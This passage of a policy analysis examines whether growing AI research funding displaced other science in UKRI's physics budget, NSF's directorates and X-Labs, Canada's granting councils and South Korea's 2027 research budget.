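|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics | 206 | 199 | 193 | −2.7% | −6% |
| Facilities that serve many fields | 182 | 183 | 156 | −15% | −14% |
| National laboratories and estates | 145 | 181 | 167 | −8% | +15% |
| International subscriptions and facilities | 335 | 295 | 350 | +19% | +4% |
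| Infrastructure projects | 124 | 143 | 35 | −75% | −72% |
| Total, including other activities | 1,040 | 1,031 | 877 | −15% | −16% |

Funding for physics and astronomy falls by 2.7 per cent in cash, or about 10 per cent in real terms at the Treasury's assumed rate of inflation. This is painful, but far less severe than the warnings in January had suggested. Most of the fall in STFC's total comes from building projects that were due to finish anyway.

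The shared facilities took a heavier cut. STFC wants to save £28 million a year on running them, partly by operating the ISIS neutron source for fewer hours and giving visiting scientists less technical help. It will spend £10 million a year less on its own computing, which will reduce researchers' access. It also expects the Hartree Centre, which helps companies use supercomputers and AI, to stop costing it money. Over these years, the AI programme may increase the total public computing available for science while many physicists get less of it.

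Nine physics and astronomy projects will lose their funding when their current grants end. One is an upgrade to LHCb, a CERN experiment that investigates why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Britain had led the plans for the upgrade. Another is e-MERLIN, a network of radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank. The observatory warned that it might have to close after losing £2.8 million of support, according to Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026). STFC also dropped a programme that applies quantum technology to fundamental physics, even though UKRI has set aside £1.0 billion for quantum technologies.

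UKRI will give STFC £135 million of temporary support until March 2029, so that STFC can make the savings gradually. In 2027 and 2028, UKRI will check whether STFC is meeting its targets for savings and outside income. If STFC misses them, UKRI may close one of the large facilities.

Opposition has grown since July, but UKRI has kept to the programme. The Institute of Physics called the cuts "ruinous" (Banks, *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, 2026). In October a survey found that only 11 per cent of early-career physicists were preparing for a research career in Britain (Times Higher Education, *UK physics postdocs ‘planning for alternative employment’*, 2026). The figure would be more informative alongside one from before the cuts, because many postdoctoral researchers leave academic research even in good years. The Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi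 joined other scientists in condemning the LHCb decision (Times Higher Education, *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal*, 2026).

In November the Prospect union, which represents STFC staff, told Chapman it had "lost confidence" in him. It objected to the cuts and to UKRI's voluntary exit scheme for staff (Salmon, 2026, *Trade union has “lost confidence” in UKRI chief executive*). Before the October Budget, the union had asked the government for a full assessment of the economic effects. The Budget instead brought the further cut to departments' capital spending. Coe reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the minister now responsible for science, had already said that part of the money for defence would have to come from DSIT's former budget.

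### Where the shortfall came from

AI spending did not cause STFC's shortfall. Dougherty knew about it in January 2025, before the spending review set UKRI's budget and almost a year before UKRI announced its AI allocation.

There is less agreement about what did cause it. Chapman gave MPs three reasons: electricity prices, exchange rates, and more new projects than UKRI could afford to run. Dougherty mainly attributed it to the projects, citing "an overabundance of ambition". STFC's costs rose by 28 per cent in three years, from £810 million in 2021–22 to £1,040 million in 2024–25. Vallance and Chapman explained in March that, under the normal rules, UKRI approves the business case for a new project separately from the budget and can go ahead before it knows the outcome of the next spending review. A council can therefore build a laser or a laboratory and later lack the money to operate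 it.

Butterworth accepted that prices and exchange rates played a part, but doubted that they explained the pressure on physics grants. Physicists had coped with the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CERN's fees depend on the size of each member's economy, so a weaker pound raises the price in pounds but also tends to reduce Britain's share. He pointed instead to a pay rise for national laboratory staff, which he thought overdue, and to extra duties from the ministry. Neither came with enough new money.

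UKRI's figures partly support him on subscriptions. The 19 per cent increase is measured from a year when payments were unusually low because of their timing, and the increase from the year before that is only 4 per cent. The heading also now includes projects such as the construction of the SKA, a giant radio telescope.

Whether STFC's budget is flat, as Chapman described it, also depends on the starting year. The core budget, excluding temporary projects, goes from £835 million in 2025–26 to £842 million in 2029–30, which is flat in cash terms. But it was £910 million in 2024–25. The dip in international payments could account for about half of that drop. The rest suggests that STFC was already absorbing a cut when the four-year settlement began.

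### The decision not to fill it

UKRI could have covered some of the shortfall, whatever its cause. Rathbone argues that higher costs can be met with more money, cuts or both, and that UKRI never explained why it chose cuts alone. More money for STFC might have meant less for something else, so UKRI favoured the areas that grew when it chose to hold STFC's budget flat. When an MP asked Dougherty where the settlement's extra money was going, she named quantum technology, AI and computing.

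The sums are large enough to make this a serious objection if they are compared fairly. The £162 million gap is for a single year, while the £1.6 billion covers four years. Closing the gap completely would have taken 58 per cent of the AI line's £280 million rise between 2026–27 and 2029–30. The AI increase, which critics single out, is the largest of several, and the money could also have come from the others. Over the same period, UKRI's yearly spending rises by £129 million on quantum technology and by £150 million on its programme for the government's "missions".

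Vallance and Chapman replied that the AI and quantum investments "were not tensioned" against physics and astronomy, meaning that nobody had weighed one against the other. Physics and astronomy grants come mostly from the budget heading for curiosity-driven research, while AI funding comes from elsewhere. The reply may accurately describe how officials worked, but it does not answer Rathbone, because UKRI set the size of every heading in the same budget round. Officials could then divide the curiosity-driven money without considering AI, but the trade-off would already have happened when UKRI set those sizes.

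Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, gave the committee evidence for such a trade-off. She quoted minutes from a 17 December meeting of STFC's advisory council, whose members expected "a major shift of funding" away from curiosity-driven research and towards priority areas. Heymans said the council did not have the figures at the time, so the minutes record only an expectation and are weaker evidence than a UKRI decision paper would be.

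The reply also leaves out most of STFC's work. Only a third of STFC's forecast costs for 2026–27 fall under curiosity-driven research, while about 62 per cent fall under the fourth heading, which includes the shared facilities later subject to the 15 per cent cut.

UKRI's better defence is its rule that a council with rising costs should first try to deal with them itself. Vallance and Chapman wrote that it would be wrong to cut the medical research budget because CERN had become more expensive. Unlike a bailout, the rule protects other fields from STFC's overcommitments and gives every council a reason to plan carefully.

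The rule works less well for machines that STFC runs on everyone's behalf. Chapman told MPs that UKRI would absorb about £100 million of the financial pressure rather than pass it to university researchers. Much of this means running the facilities more cheaply. That could still affect researchers, such as a biologist who gets less help or less time on a machine despite having had no say in STFC's plans.

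UKRI has also shown that it can make exceptions to the rule. It will fund the £135 million of temporary support for STFC through underspends and delayed work across its whole portfolio, including other councils' fields. This makes it hard to argue that the AI and physics budgets are unrelated. The support ends in 2029–30, when the AI budget line reaches its highest level.

On this evidence, growth in AI spending probably made UKRI less willing to fill the gap, but it is impossible to say by how much. Without the AI programmes, the money might have gone to STFC, quantum technology or companies, or stayed with the Treasury.

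### The missing comparison with earlier years

Better figures for the years before the reform would reduce this uncertainty. In February, Chapman conceded that a comparison with earlier budgets was possible after all, but said it would take a lot of work. UKRI had never recorded whether a grant was for curiosity-driven research, a government priority or economic growth. It also does not know in detail how universities spent their block grants. Onwurah objected that her committee could not hold UKRI to account for a change it could not measure.

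UKRI then sent the committee the chart that maps the old budget onto the new one. It offers some support for Chapman's claim that curiosity-driven research is safe. Funding for projects that researchers propose rises 11 per cent, from £737 million in 2025–26 to £815 million in 2026–27. But these projects receive less than a quarter of the money under the curiosity-driven heading. Most of the rest is block grants, which, as Butterworth pointed out, universities spend on every kind of research. In April, Vallance and Chapman wrote that the budget for curiosity-driven research would grow with the economy, but the published allocations are flat in cash terms, partly because of transfers to other headings.

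The mapping is little help on AI. UKRI says the new system brings together work that several councils used to fund separately, so some of the £1.6 billion must be old spending under a new label. UKRI gives no figure for that older spending, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the AI funding is new.

Chapman's reasons for not producing a full comparison do not really apply to this narrower question. He told Onwurah that UKRI could identify the subject and recipient of each past grant, but not its purpose. An estimate of what the councils spent on AI in 2025–26 needs only the subject. It would leave out block grants, and people would disagree somewhat about what counts as AI, but it would take far less work than recoding the entire budget.

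UKRI has already done something similar for research that lost funding. Chapman promised MPs that UKRI would be open about past spending in any area it decided to give lower priority, and in July UKRI published STFC's costs back to 2021–22. Physicists can therefore measure their losses against spending before the reform, but the public figures for the AI budget line start in the reform's first year.

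## How money moved inside United States science agencies

American budget headings mostly stayed the same, whereas British headings changed in the same year that the AI line grew. Congress gave the main research account of the National Science Foundation (NSF) $7,176.5 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.) Because the total did not change in cash terms, one office within the account could gain money only if another lost it.

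### Who gained and who lost

NSF divides most of this account among directorates. Six cover groups of disciplines: biology, computing, engineering, geosciences, the social sciences, and mathematics with the physical sciences. A newer one, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), opened in 2022 and helps turn research into products and companies. In *IMHO*, Joel Widder (2026), a longtime NSF advocate, compared NSF's current plan for 2026 with its 2024 budget. He thinks TIP has grown at the expense of the older directorates.

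| Part of the research account | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| TIP | +$283m (+46%) |
| Six older directorates | −$860m (−16%) |
| Other offices (the remainder) | +$577m |
| Whole account | 0 |

The social sciences lost 40 per cent, biology 27, geosciences 22 and engineering 17. Computing and the physical sciences lost less, but more than 5 per cent.

NSF's tables support the 2024 starting point, showing $617.9 million for TIP that year. Taking the other offices and the education budget out of the 2024 total leaves about $5.3 billion for the six older directorates, and $860 million is 16 per cent of that. The 2026 figures depend on Widder's reading of NSF's plan. NSF's budget request of April 2026 gives no 2026 figures for individual directorates. NSF did not send its plan to the White House budget office until 12 June, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, a public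 copy of the budget office's records.

Congress had tried to prevent such cuts. The agreement behind the 2026 law directed NSF to distribute money "equitably" among the basic research directorates and TIP, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF could not cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. By Widder's figures, all six older directorates were cut by more than that. The limit appears in the text that accompanies the law. Agencies usually follow that text, but it does not bind them as the law does.

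These cuts were deeper than TIP's growth required. Spreading its $283 million increase evenly over the rest of the account would have cut every other office by 4.3 per cent, which is within Congress's limit. The six older directorates lost three times the 5.3 per cent they would have lost if they had paid for the whole increase.

Twice as much money went to offices that have attracted far less attention. Widder says most of it went to Integrative Activities, mission support and polar programmes. Integrative Activities pays for work that spans the agency, including grants for states that win little NSF money. The other offices' combined budget grew by almost half from NSF's 2024 figures, about as fast as TIP's. NSF has not explained this growth, and some of the money in the agency-wide budget may later be put to another use.

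The choice of starting year makes the case against TIP look stronger than it is. NSF gave TIP about $880 million in 2023, then cut that by 30 per cent when Congress reduced the agency's budget. Measured from 2023, TIP grew by only about 2 per cent. A comparison with 2021 avoids the dip. On that basis, Widder finds that TIP's programmes grew by 144 per cent while the older directorates shrank by 17 per cent, before adjusting for inflation.

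The social sciences directorate's budget, excluding its statistics centre, fell from $216 million in 2024 to $150 million in 2025, while TIP's stayed at $617.9 million. More than half of the social sciences' loss therefore came before TIP gained anything. NSF plans to close the directorate in 2027 and keep only the continuing grants that match the administration's priorities. Researchers have sued to stop the plan, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. The administration wants this cut for its own sake and would probably have made it even without a new technology programme to fund.

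### Why TIP is not an AI line

TIP spends most of its money on things other than AI. By NSF's count, AI made up $72 million of TIP's 2024 budget, or about 12 per cent. By law, 41 per cent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. TIP also funds regional innovation centres and partnerships between universities and companies.

The computing directorate had nearly five times as much AI money in 2024, $342 million, which was more than half of NSF's AI total. Yet it is one of the six directorates that shrank, which suggests that NSF was not only trying to move money into AI research. The directorate may have protected its AI grants by cutting other computer science, but NSF has not published the figures that would show this.

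Widder calls 2026 the "cleanest experiment we will ever get". The fixed total removes one of the main doubts about the British figures, because TIP's extra money could not have come from outside the account. The comparison is good evidence of who lost money, but it is weak evidence of why, because much else changed at NSF in the same two years. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025 and that the White House fired its entire governing board in April 2026. NSF also abolished the 37 divisions inside its directorates.

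### How the cuts reached the programmes

NSF was slow to award grants in 2026 even after Congress had approved the money. The White House budget office demanded a detailed spending plan, including milestones and expected contracts. Until the office had that plan, NSF could spend only on salaries and legally required payments, according to OpenOMB's records. By mid-April, NSF had made 613 grants, about a fifth of the usual number for that point in the year, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). Their total value was about a third of normal. Every directorate was behind, which suggests a general delay more than a choice between fields.

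Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more, although its total budget was only 3 per cent smaller. The best evidence was an internal memo of 18 June from the head of a unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate. The unit had received about $260 million in 2025 and would lose 30 per cent of that, or about $78 million. Its head warned that the cut would affect all the unit's core programmes, as well as centres and facilities.

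Some units learned their budgets only in mid-June, five months after Congress had passed the law and three and a half months before the fiscal year ended. Some cuts affected proposals that had already passed expert review. Widder quotes another memo, which told programme officers to withdraw recommendations already waiting for approval and said, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (the scientists who lead the projects). *Science*'s sources also described cuts of 60 per cent to each of three core geosciences programmes.

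Figures for the slowdown differ. Mervis cites an estimate that by mid-June NSF had made only an eighth as many new grants as the year before, while Widder puts awards by late June at roughly half the previous year's number. Either way, many researchers had to wait months for decisions. NSF may still make some of these grants, because Congress lets it commit its research money over two years.

People inside and outside NSF, speaking anonymously, told Mervis they suspected the agency was saving money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme it had announced in May. The June memo documents a cut but not where the money would go. NSF declined to comment.

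### X-Labs and the unspent $1.4 billion

X-Labs will pay full-time teams to build new scientific tools and technologies. NSF says such work is hard to do through ordinary grants and laboratories, and wants the teams to get far enough for private investors to take over. TIP runs the programme through flexible contracts and pays teams as they reach agreed milestones. NSF's call for proposals offers each team up to $1.5 million for a planning phase and then up to $50 million a year.

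The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) supports the large-team approach because earlier organisations of this type have built tools that whole new fields can use. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, told Mervis that she was troubled by the programme's applied focus and the cuts to basic research, because new technology also starts with discovery research. A person could support large teams but still object to funding them from grants that Congress had tried to protect.

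Only part of X-Labs is about AI. NSF has chosen five topics:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- quantum systems
- AI for physical systems, which NSF now calls "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems"
- "From Sequence to Function"
- "Computation at the Limit of Physics"

NSF has not said how it will divide the money among the topics. An equal split would give the AI topic $300 million. NSF describes X-Labs as an investment over the next decade, while Mervis reported awards lasting six years, so the AI topic might receive $30 million to $50 million a year. That is 3 to 5 per cent of what NSF counted as AI spending in 2025.

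The other topics will also include AI work. On 7 December, NSF named the first seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. One team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, plans microscopes designed around AI. In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed 25 "X-Labs" for AI in science, each with $10 million to $50 million a year, according to APS News (2026). NSF kept the name and the upper funding limit but widened the subject beyond AI.

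Almost none of the $1.5 billion can have reached a laboratory in fiscal 2026. R&D World reported that the planning phase starts in December and lasts nine months. The first seven teams can receive at most $1.5 million each, or $10.5 million in total. If NSF cut basic research because of X-Labs, it was setting money aside for later.

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026). The newspaper described this as a way to work around Congress. The budget office's records also show an estimated $1.7 billion of 2026 research money carried into the new fiscal year. Some carry-over is normal for money that can be spent over two years, so the estimate probably overstates what NSF held back on purpose.

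The withheld $1.4 billion and the older directorates' $860 million loss can't meaningfully be added because they measure different things. The $860 million comes from Widder's comparison of what NSF planned to give each office, while the $1.4 billion is the newspaper's figure for money that NSF did not spend, whichever office it was meant for. TIP's whole plan for 2026 was $901 million, so even if NSF spent none of it, about $500 million of the withheld money was meant for other offices.

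The size of X-Labs gives NSF a motive to save. For 2027 the White House wants to cut TIP to $350 million, of which $108 million would go to small businesses. That would leave $242 million for everything else, including the regional innovation centres. X-Labs would need about $250 million a year if NSF spread the $1.5 billion over six years. NSF would struggle to pay for that out of the requested budget, but would find it much easier with $1.4 billion already available.

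Other explanations are possible. An agency that has lost a third of its staff and needs approval for its spending plans may fail to award grants in time. The administration had also asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, and withholding money achieves part of that cut without a vote. NSF has until the end of September 2027 to commit the money, and how it does so should make the reason clearer. The first teams will finish planning at about the same time, so any large awards to them from the 2026 money would have to follow very quickly.

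### What NSF counts as AI

NSF's own AI total is a better guide to AI spending than TIP's budget, although it overlaps with other programmes. The AI total includes a national pool of computing for researchers. The table compares this total with NSF's regular annual budget.

| | AI, $ million | NSF budget, $ million | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 plan | 636 | 9,060 | 7.0% |
| 2025 plan | 965 | 8,826 | 10.9% |
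| 2026 request | 655 | 3,903 | 16.8% |
| 2026 law | not published | 8,750 | – |
| 2027 request | 655 | 3,963 | 16.5% |

The 2026 request would have cut the agency's budget by 57 per cent from its 2024 level while adding almost no money for AI, which would have more than doubled AI's share of it. Congress rejected the request, so the figures show what the White House wanted rather than what researchers received.

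Protecting AI would have caused an estimated 7 per cent of the proposed loss to other fields. If AI had taken the same percentage cut as the rest of the agency, its funding would have fallen to $274 million. Keeping it at $655 million would have taken another $381 million from other work, which would have lost about $5.2 billion in all. The other 93 per cent of that loss would have come from the White House's proposed cut to the agency's total budget.

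The request would also have shifted AI money between fields. AI funding would have fallen from $342 million to $285 million in computing, but risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. The priority was therefore mostly the use of AI in other sciences, with somewhat less money for research on AI itself.

For scientists in those fields, AI would have become one of the few parts of the budget that was not shrinking. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate had $1,554 million in 2024, of which $73 million, or about 5 per cent, counted as AI. The request would have cut the directorate to $515 million and raised its AI funding to $90 million, or 17 per cent of its budget. Funding for everything else in the directorate would have fallen by 71 per cent. Such a cut gives physicists a strong incentive to describe their projects as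 AI, which would make the AI totals even less reliable.

Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the 2027 request would cut NSF's funding for AI by 32 per cent and for quantum science by 37 per cent, although NSF had named them its two "Frontier Initiatives" of the highest strategic importance. NSF's total budget would fall by 55 per cent from its 2025 level, so AI's share would again rise while its funding fell.

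The White House requested $655.23 million for AI at NSF in 2027, the same amount as for 2026. The request appears as a 32 per cent cut because NSF now compares it with the $965 million of AI spending it counted for 2025, instead of with 2024 spending.

Although NSF also lists advanced materials and manufacturing among its priorities, the 2027 request would cut their funding by 70 per cent, more than the agency's average cut. Overall, NSF expected to make 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, and to fund 7 per cent of proposals instead of 18 per cent.

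The rise in AI spending from 2024 to 2025 has had much less attention than the two requests, although Congress actually provided this money. NSF's AI total rose by $330 million, or 52 per cent, while its research and education budgets together stayed at $8,348.5 million. If the whole increase was new work on AI, everything else in those budgets lost 4.3 per cent in cash terms. That would show AI growing at the expense of other science more clearly than anything in TIP's accounts.

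NSF does not explain the rise. TIP's total budget did not change that year and the older directorates' combined budget fell slightly, so the increase must have happened mostly inside existing programmes. Some grants may have moved from other subjects to AI, while others may have supported the same research as before but been counted as AI under a broader definition. A breakdown by directorate would help to separate the two, but the 2027 request does not give one.

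NSF also has not published an AI total for 2026, the year of the deepest cuts to the older directorates. A total well above $965 million would strengthen the argument that AI displaced other research, while one below that would suggest that AI researchers lost money too.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House's largest AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order in November 2025 and initially had no defined budget. The order put the Department of Energy, which runs many of the national laboratories, at the centre of the programme. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, attached $5 billion to the mission. According to Scientific American, the White House said the money would go to research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities.

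Very little of this money looks new, since agencies are to take it from their own budgets while total federal research funding falls. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget, so the agencies could pay only with unspent 2026 money or with money Congress had not approved.

NSF's plans are consistent with this account. In its 2027 request, NSF says its spending will support the Genesis Mission through automated experiments and very large datasets for training AI systems, and it promises new research institutes on AI for science. However, the AI total that covers NSF's AI work is $310 million lower than in 2025. NSF's contribution to the mission would therefore have to come out of a smaller AI budget, partly at the expense of other AI research.

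The Energy Department has not received an increase on the scale of the pledge either. Congress raised the budget of its Office of Science, which funds basic research, by 1.9 per cent, or about $160 million, to $8.4 billion in 2026, Physics Today reported. Funding for a wider group of the department's research activities fell by 0.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The $5 billion pledge is also larger than the estimated $4.2 billion that the federal government counted as AI research in 2025. It may cover several years, or include computers and datasets that the count leaves out. It may also include projects that agencies had already planned and now describe as part of the mission. Money that an agency takes from another subject could still be new to AI, but the other subject's loss would be displacement. Estimating how much of the $5 billion was displaced from other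 subjects would require a list of the projects and of what each agency would otherwise have funded.

The White House published a new science strategy in the same month. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that two recent White House documents could disrupt how the federal government chooses which scientists, research groups and projects to fund. Such changes can redirect money without altering the total. NSF had already reorganised its budget request to follow a September 2025 memo in which the White House asked for public investment to bring the country "strategic advantage".

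At the July hearing, lawmakers also questioned Kratsios about the large differences between NSF's planned spending and its allocations. Kratsios did not know the details but said that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. He defended the proposal to give political appointees the final say over grants by arguing that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking work. If the proposal takes effect, officials could favour AI when deciding individual grants, and budget tables organised by discipline would show little of the effect.

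### Congress and the 2027 budget

Congress has again resisted the White House's cuts, though the two chambers disagree about how far to go. The House committee's bill gives NSF $7.0 billion, a fifth less than in 2026, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026). The committee told NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, particularly AI and quantum computing.

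The House bill would cut combined NSF funding for research and education by 21 per cent, from $8,115 million in 2026 to $6,440 million. The research account would fall by only 10 per cent, but it would also have to cover science education, which the bill moves into it. The committee also set aside $250 million for states that win little NSF funding and rejected the closure of two observatories, which leaves less for programmes it did not mention.

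The House total for NSF is 21 per cent below the 2025 level. If NSF kept AI spending at its 2025 level of $965 million, all its other work would lose 23 per cent, slightly more than if the cut were spread evenly. Most of the cuts to other fields would again result from the smaller overall budget, unless NSF also increased AI spending substantially.

The Senate committee would avoid the problem by giving NSF a modest increase. According to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), the committee published its draft in November after a long delay. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports research on AI and quantum science, but also promises money for NSF's core research and for TIP. After what happened in 2026, researchers have reason to doubt that NSF will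 divide the money as promised, however large the total.

The two chambers are unlikely to settle their differences before current funding runs out on 11 December. By the end of November, the most likely outcome was a temporary extension into early 2027, according to Trapnell (2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On 8 December, House appropriators published a bill that would extend most funding until 19 March (Rosenberg, 2026, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*). It contains full-year budgets for military construction, veterans and Congress, but none for the science agencies. The Senate was still pursuing a broader deal that day (Desjardins, 2026, *House and Senate Republicans at odds over how to avoid government shutdown*).

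An extension would keep NSF running at roughly its 2026 level until nearly halfway through the fiscal year, and NSF would also have the money carried over from 2026. If NSF used that money for ordinary grants, the older directorates could recover some of their losses. For now, that decision is up to NSF and the White House budget office, which requires a revised plan before NSF departs from the one it submitted in June.

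## Other ways of paying for AI: Canada, South Korea and the European Union

In Britain and the United States, AI spending mostly grew inside science budgets that were barely growing. Governments elsewhere have found the money in other ways. A government can raise the whole research budget and give AI part of the increase, hold the total steady and move money to AI from other research, or pay for AI from its industrial or investment budgets without changing the research budget.

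Raising the total research budget and using industrial money should both protect funding for other science, but neither is certain to. An increase may only make up for an earlier cut, and some of the money for an industrial project may come from a research programme. Governments also combine these approaches. Canada has paid for AI computing mostly outside its research grants, South Korea has combined a growing research budget with industrial money, and the European Union has drawn partly on its main research programme.

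### Canada: computing money from outside the granting councils

Canada's 2024 budget raised funding for both ordinary research and AI computing. Three federal granting councils fund university researchers, one in health, one in the natural sciences and engineering, and one in the social sciences and humanities. The budget gave them an extra C$1.8 billion over five years for core grants and C$748.3 million a year after that, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The government also committed up to C$2 billion to AI computing. Half was for public machines, up to C$700 million was for expanding data centres with private investors, and up to C$300 million was to help smaller firms pay for computing time, according to *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (Government of Canada, 2024).

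The two have had different treatment since.

| Federal budget | Research grants and researchers | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8bn more over five years for core grants; $825m more for students and postdoctoral researchers | Up to $2bn |
| 2025 | $83m a year less for the councils; up to $1.7bn to recruit researchers from abroad | $925.6m over five years, including $800m already set aside |
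| 2026 | No comparable new money for basic research programmes | Financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity |

Only $125.6 million of the $925.6 million announced for computing in 2025 was new. The other $800 million was already in the government's plans, according to *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, a Government of Canada briefing note for ministers. Signal49 Research's *The Future is Now*, however, welcomes the full $925.6 million as an addition to the existing computing strategy. The $800 million probably comes from the $2 billion promised in 2024, in which case adding the two budgets' announcements together counts it twice.

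The councils' loss came from a government-wide spending review. The Department of Finance Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* requires them to save 2 per cent of their budgets under review, or $83.0 million a year from 2026–27 with no end date. That implies a combined base of about $4.15 billion, which is only part of federal research spending because it excludes the government's own laboratories. Most departments had to find savings of up to 15 per cent, so the councils' target was comparatively low. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) noted that the budget did not disclose how the councils would make the cuts.

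The government budgeted for computing separately from the council savings. It had set aside most of the computing money before it announced the savings. The councils' 2 per cent target also applied to the defence department, the border agency and the ministry for Indigenous services, which suggests that it was a general rule for protected bodies rather than a sum chosen to pay for AI. The amounts also differ, with the councils losing $332 million over four years, more than two and a half times the new computing money in the 2025 budget.

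An indirect link is harder to rule out. The finance department described the review as a way to "spend less, to enable more investments in Canadians and the economy". Savings go into the same treasury that funds new programmes, so some of the $83 million a year may in effect have helped to pay for computing. Even if all of the new $125.6 million came from the councils, it would account for a little over a third of what they lost in those four years.

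Ordinary grants should still end up larger than before 2024. The annual saving is 11 per cent of the $748.3 million a year that the councils were eventually due to gain, and the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Budget 2025 analysis* found that the earlier increase "appears to remain in effect". But the increase comes late. The $1.8 billion averages $360 million a year, less than half the eventual annual amount, so researchers are relying on future governments to provide the full increase promised in 2024.

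Federal laboratories are losing a larger share of their budgets than the councils, and have attracted less attention. The National Research Council, which runs many of them, must save $95 million in 2026–27 and $191 million by 2028–29, and plans to give up some areas of research. The agriculture and fisheries departments and the food inspection agency will also reduce some of their science. The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for university research equipment, will face "targeted reductions", though the finance department does not give the amount. The department does not link any of these cuts to the cost of AI computing. AI appears in the review mainly as a tool for saving money on administration.

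One small item does look like displacement. The 2025 budget allocated $4.5 million a year for Statistics Canada to measure the use of AI and other technologies, all from the agency's existing resources. The agency also had to save $54 million in 2026–27. It will collect some data less often and in less detail, so new statistics on AI will compete with older series for funding.

Canada's latest budget, on 5 November 2026, moved further towards industrial funding. The government proposed to back 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026). In *Budget 2026*, an analysis for the campaign group Evidence for Democracy, Bains (2026) found a heavy emphasis on commercial research and no comparable new money for basic research across disciplines. The group had asked for core grants to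 rise by at least 10 per cent a year.

Grants are also losing value to inflation, which Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to energy prices. The government chose to put new money into computing rather than make up that loss, much as UKRI chose not to cover the physics council's rising costs.

The arrangement also has an end date. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* describes an open call to build a public supercomputer. ISED is the federal ministry for both industry and science, so the money is not purely industrial, but it is separate from the councils' budgets. Torys (2026), a law firm, puts the funding at up to $890 million over seven years from 2026–27 for design, construction and operation. That is up to about $127 million a year, or 3 per cent of the councils' base. If the government then expects the councils or universities to run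 the machine, the cost will come out of funding for other research from the eighth year.

### South Korea: a rising total after a cut

South Korea is the clearest case of a government adding money to research as a whole. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the government allocated a record 35.5 trillion won, or about $23.9 billion, for 2026. That was 19.9 per cent more than in 2025, so the 2025 budget must have been about 29.6 trillion won. Some of the increase only restored funding that the previous government, under Yoon Suk-yeol, cut in 2024.

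The budget bill that the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026 would add another 11.1 per cent, but the National Assembly can change the bill. The table uses the figures in Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026). The 2026 amounts for AI and for the "SEED" projects are calculated from the reported growth rates.

| Research budget, trillion won | 2026 | 2027 bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
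| Total | 35.5 | 39.5 | +11% |
| AI, one of ten strategic technologies | 2.4 | 4.1 | +69% |
| Three "mega-projects": semiconductors, AI data centres and AI for physical systems | 4.9 | 5.8 | +18% |
| Seven "SEED" projects, including nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology | 2.8 | 3.7 | +34% |

AI accounts for about 1.7 trillion won of the roughly 4 trillion won increase in the research budget. The rest of the budget still grows by about 7 per cent in cash terms, so the total shows no sign that AI spending is displacing other research. No British or American funder described earlier can offer that much growth outside AI.

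The total rises by 11 per cent, but a field on none of the table's three priority lists could see almost no growth. If the lists do not overlap, all remaining research grows by less than 2 per cent, from about 25.5 to 25.9 trillion won. Inflation of 2 per cent would turn that into a small real loss. The lists probably do overlap, since two of the mega-projects are about AI, so the remaining research should grow somewhat faster than this.

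Basic research seems to be in roughly that position. It receives about 3 trillion won, less than 8 per cent of the research budget. Gu Hyuk-chae, the first vice minister of science, responded to worries about neglect by pointing out that the amount had risen from the previous year, though he conceded that the increase was relatively small. Basic research would have needed an increase of about 0.3 trillion won to grow as fast as the total research budget. The ministry had promised a wider "safety net" for basic research in 2026, within a 6.4 trillion won science programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT to Inject 6.4 Trillion Won into R&D in 2026*.

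Basic research funding is therefore growing again, but it may still have less buying power than it had before the 2024 cut, because Gu compared 2027 only with 2026. The government's instructions for the 2027 budget also favour quick returns, which much basic research would not produce. In March the vice minister for innovation, Park In-kyu, presented a plan for research to "promptly generate results that can be felt by the public".

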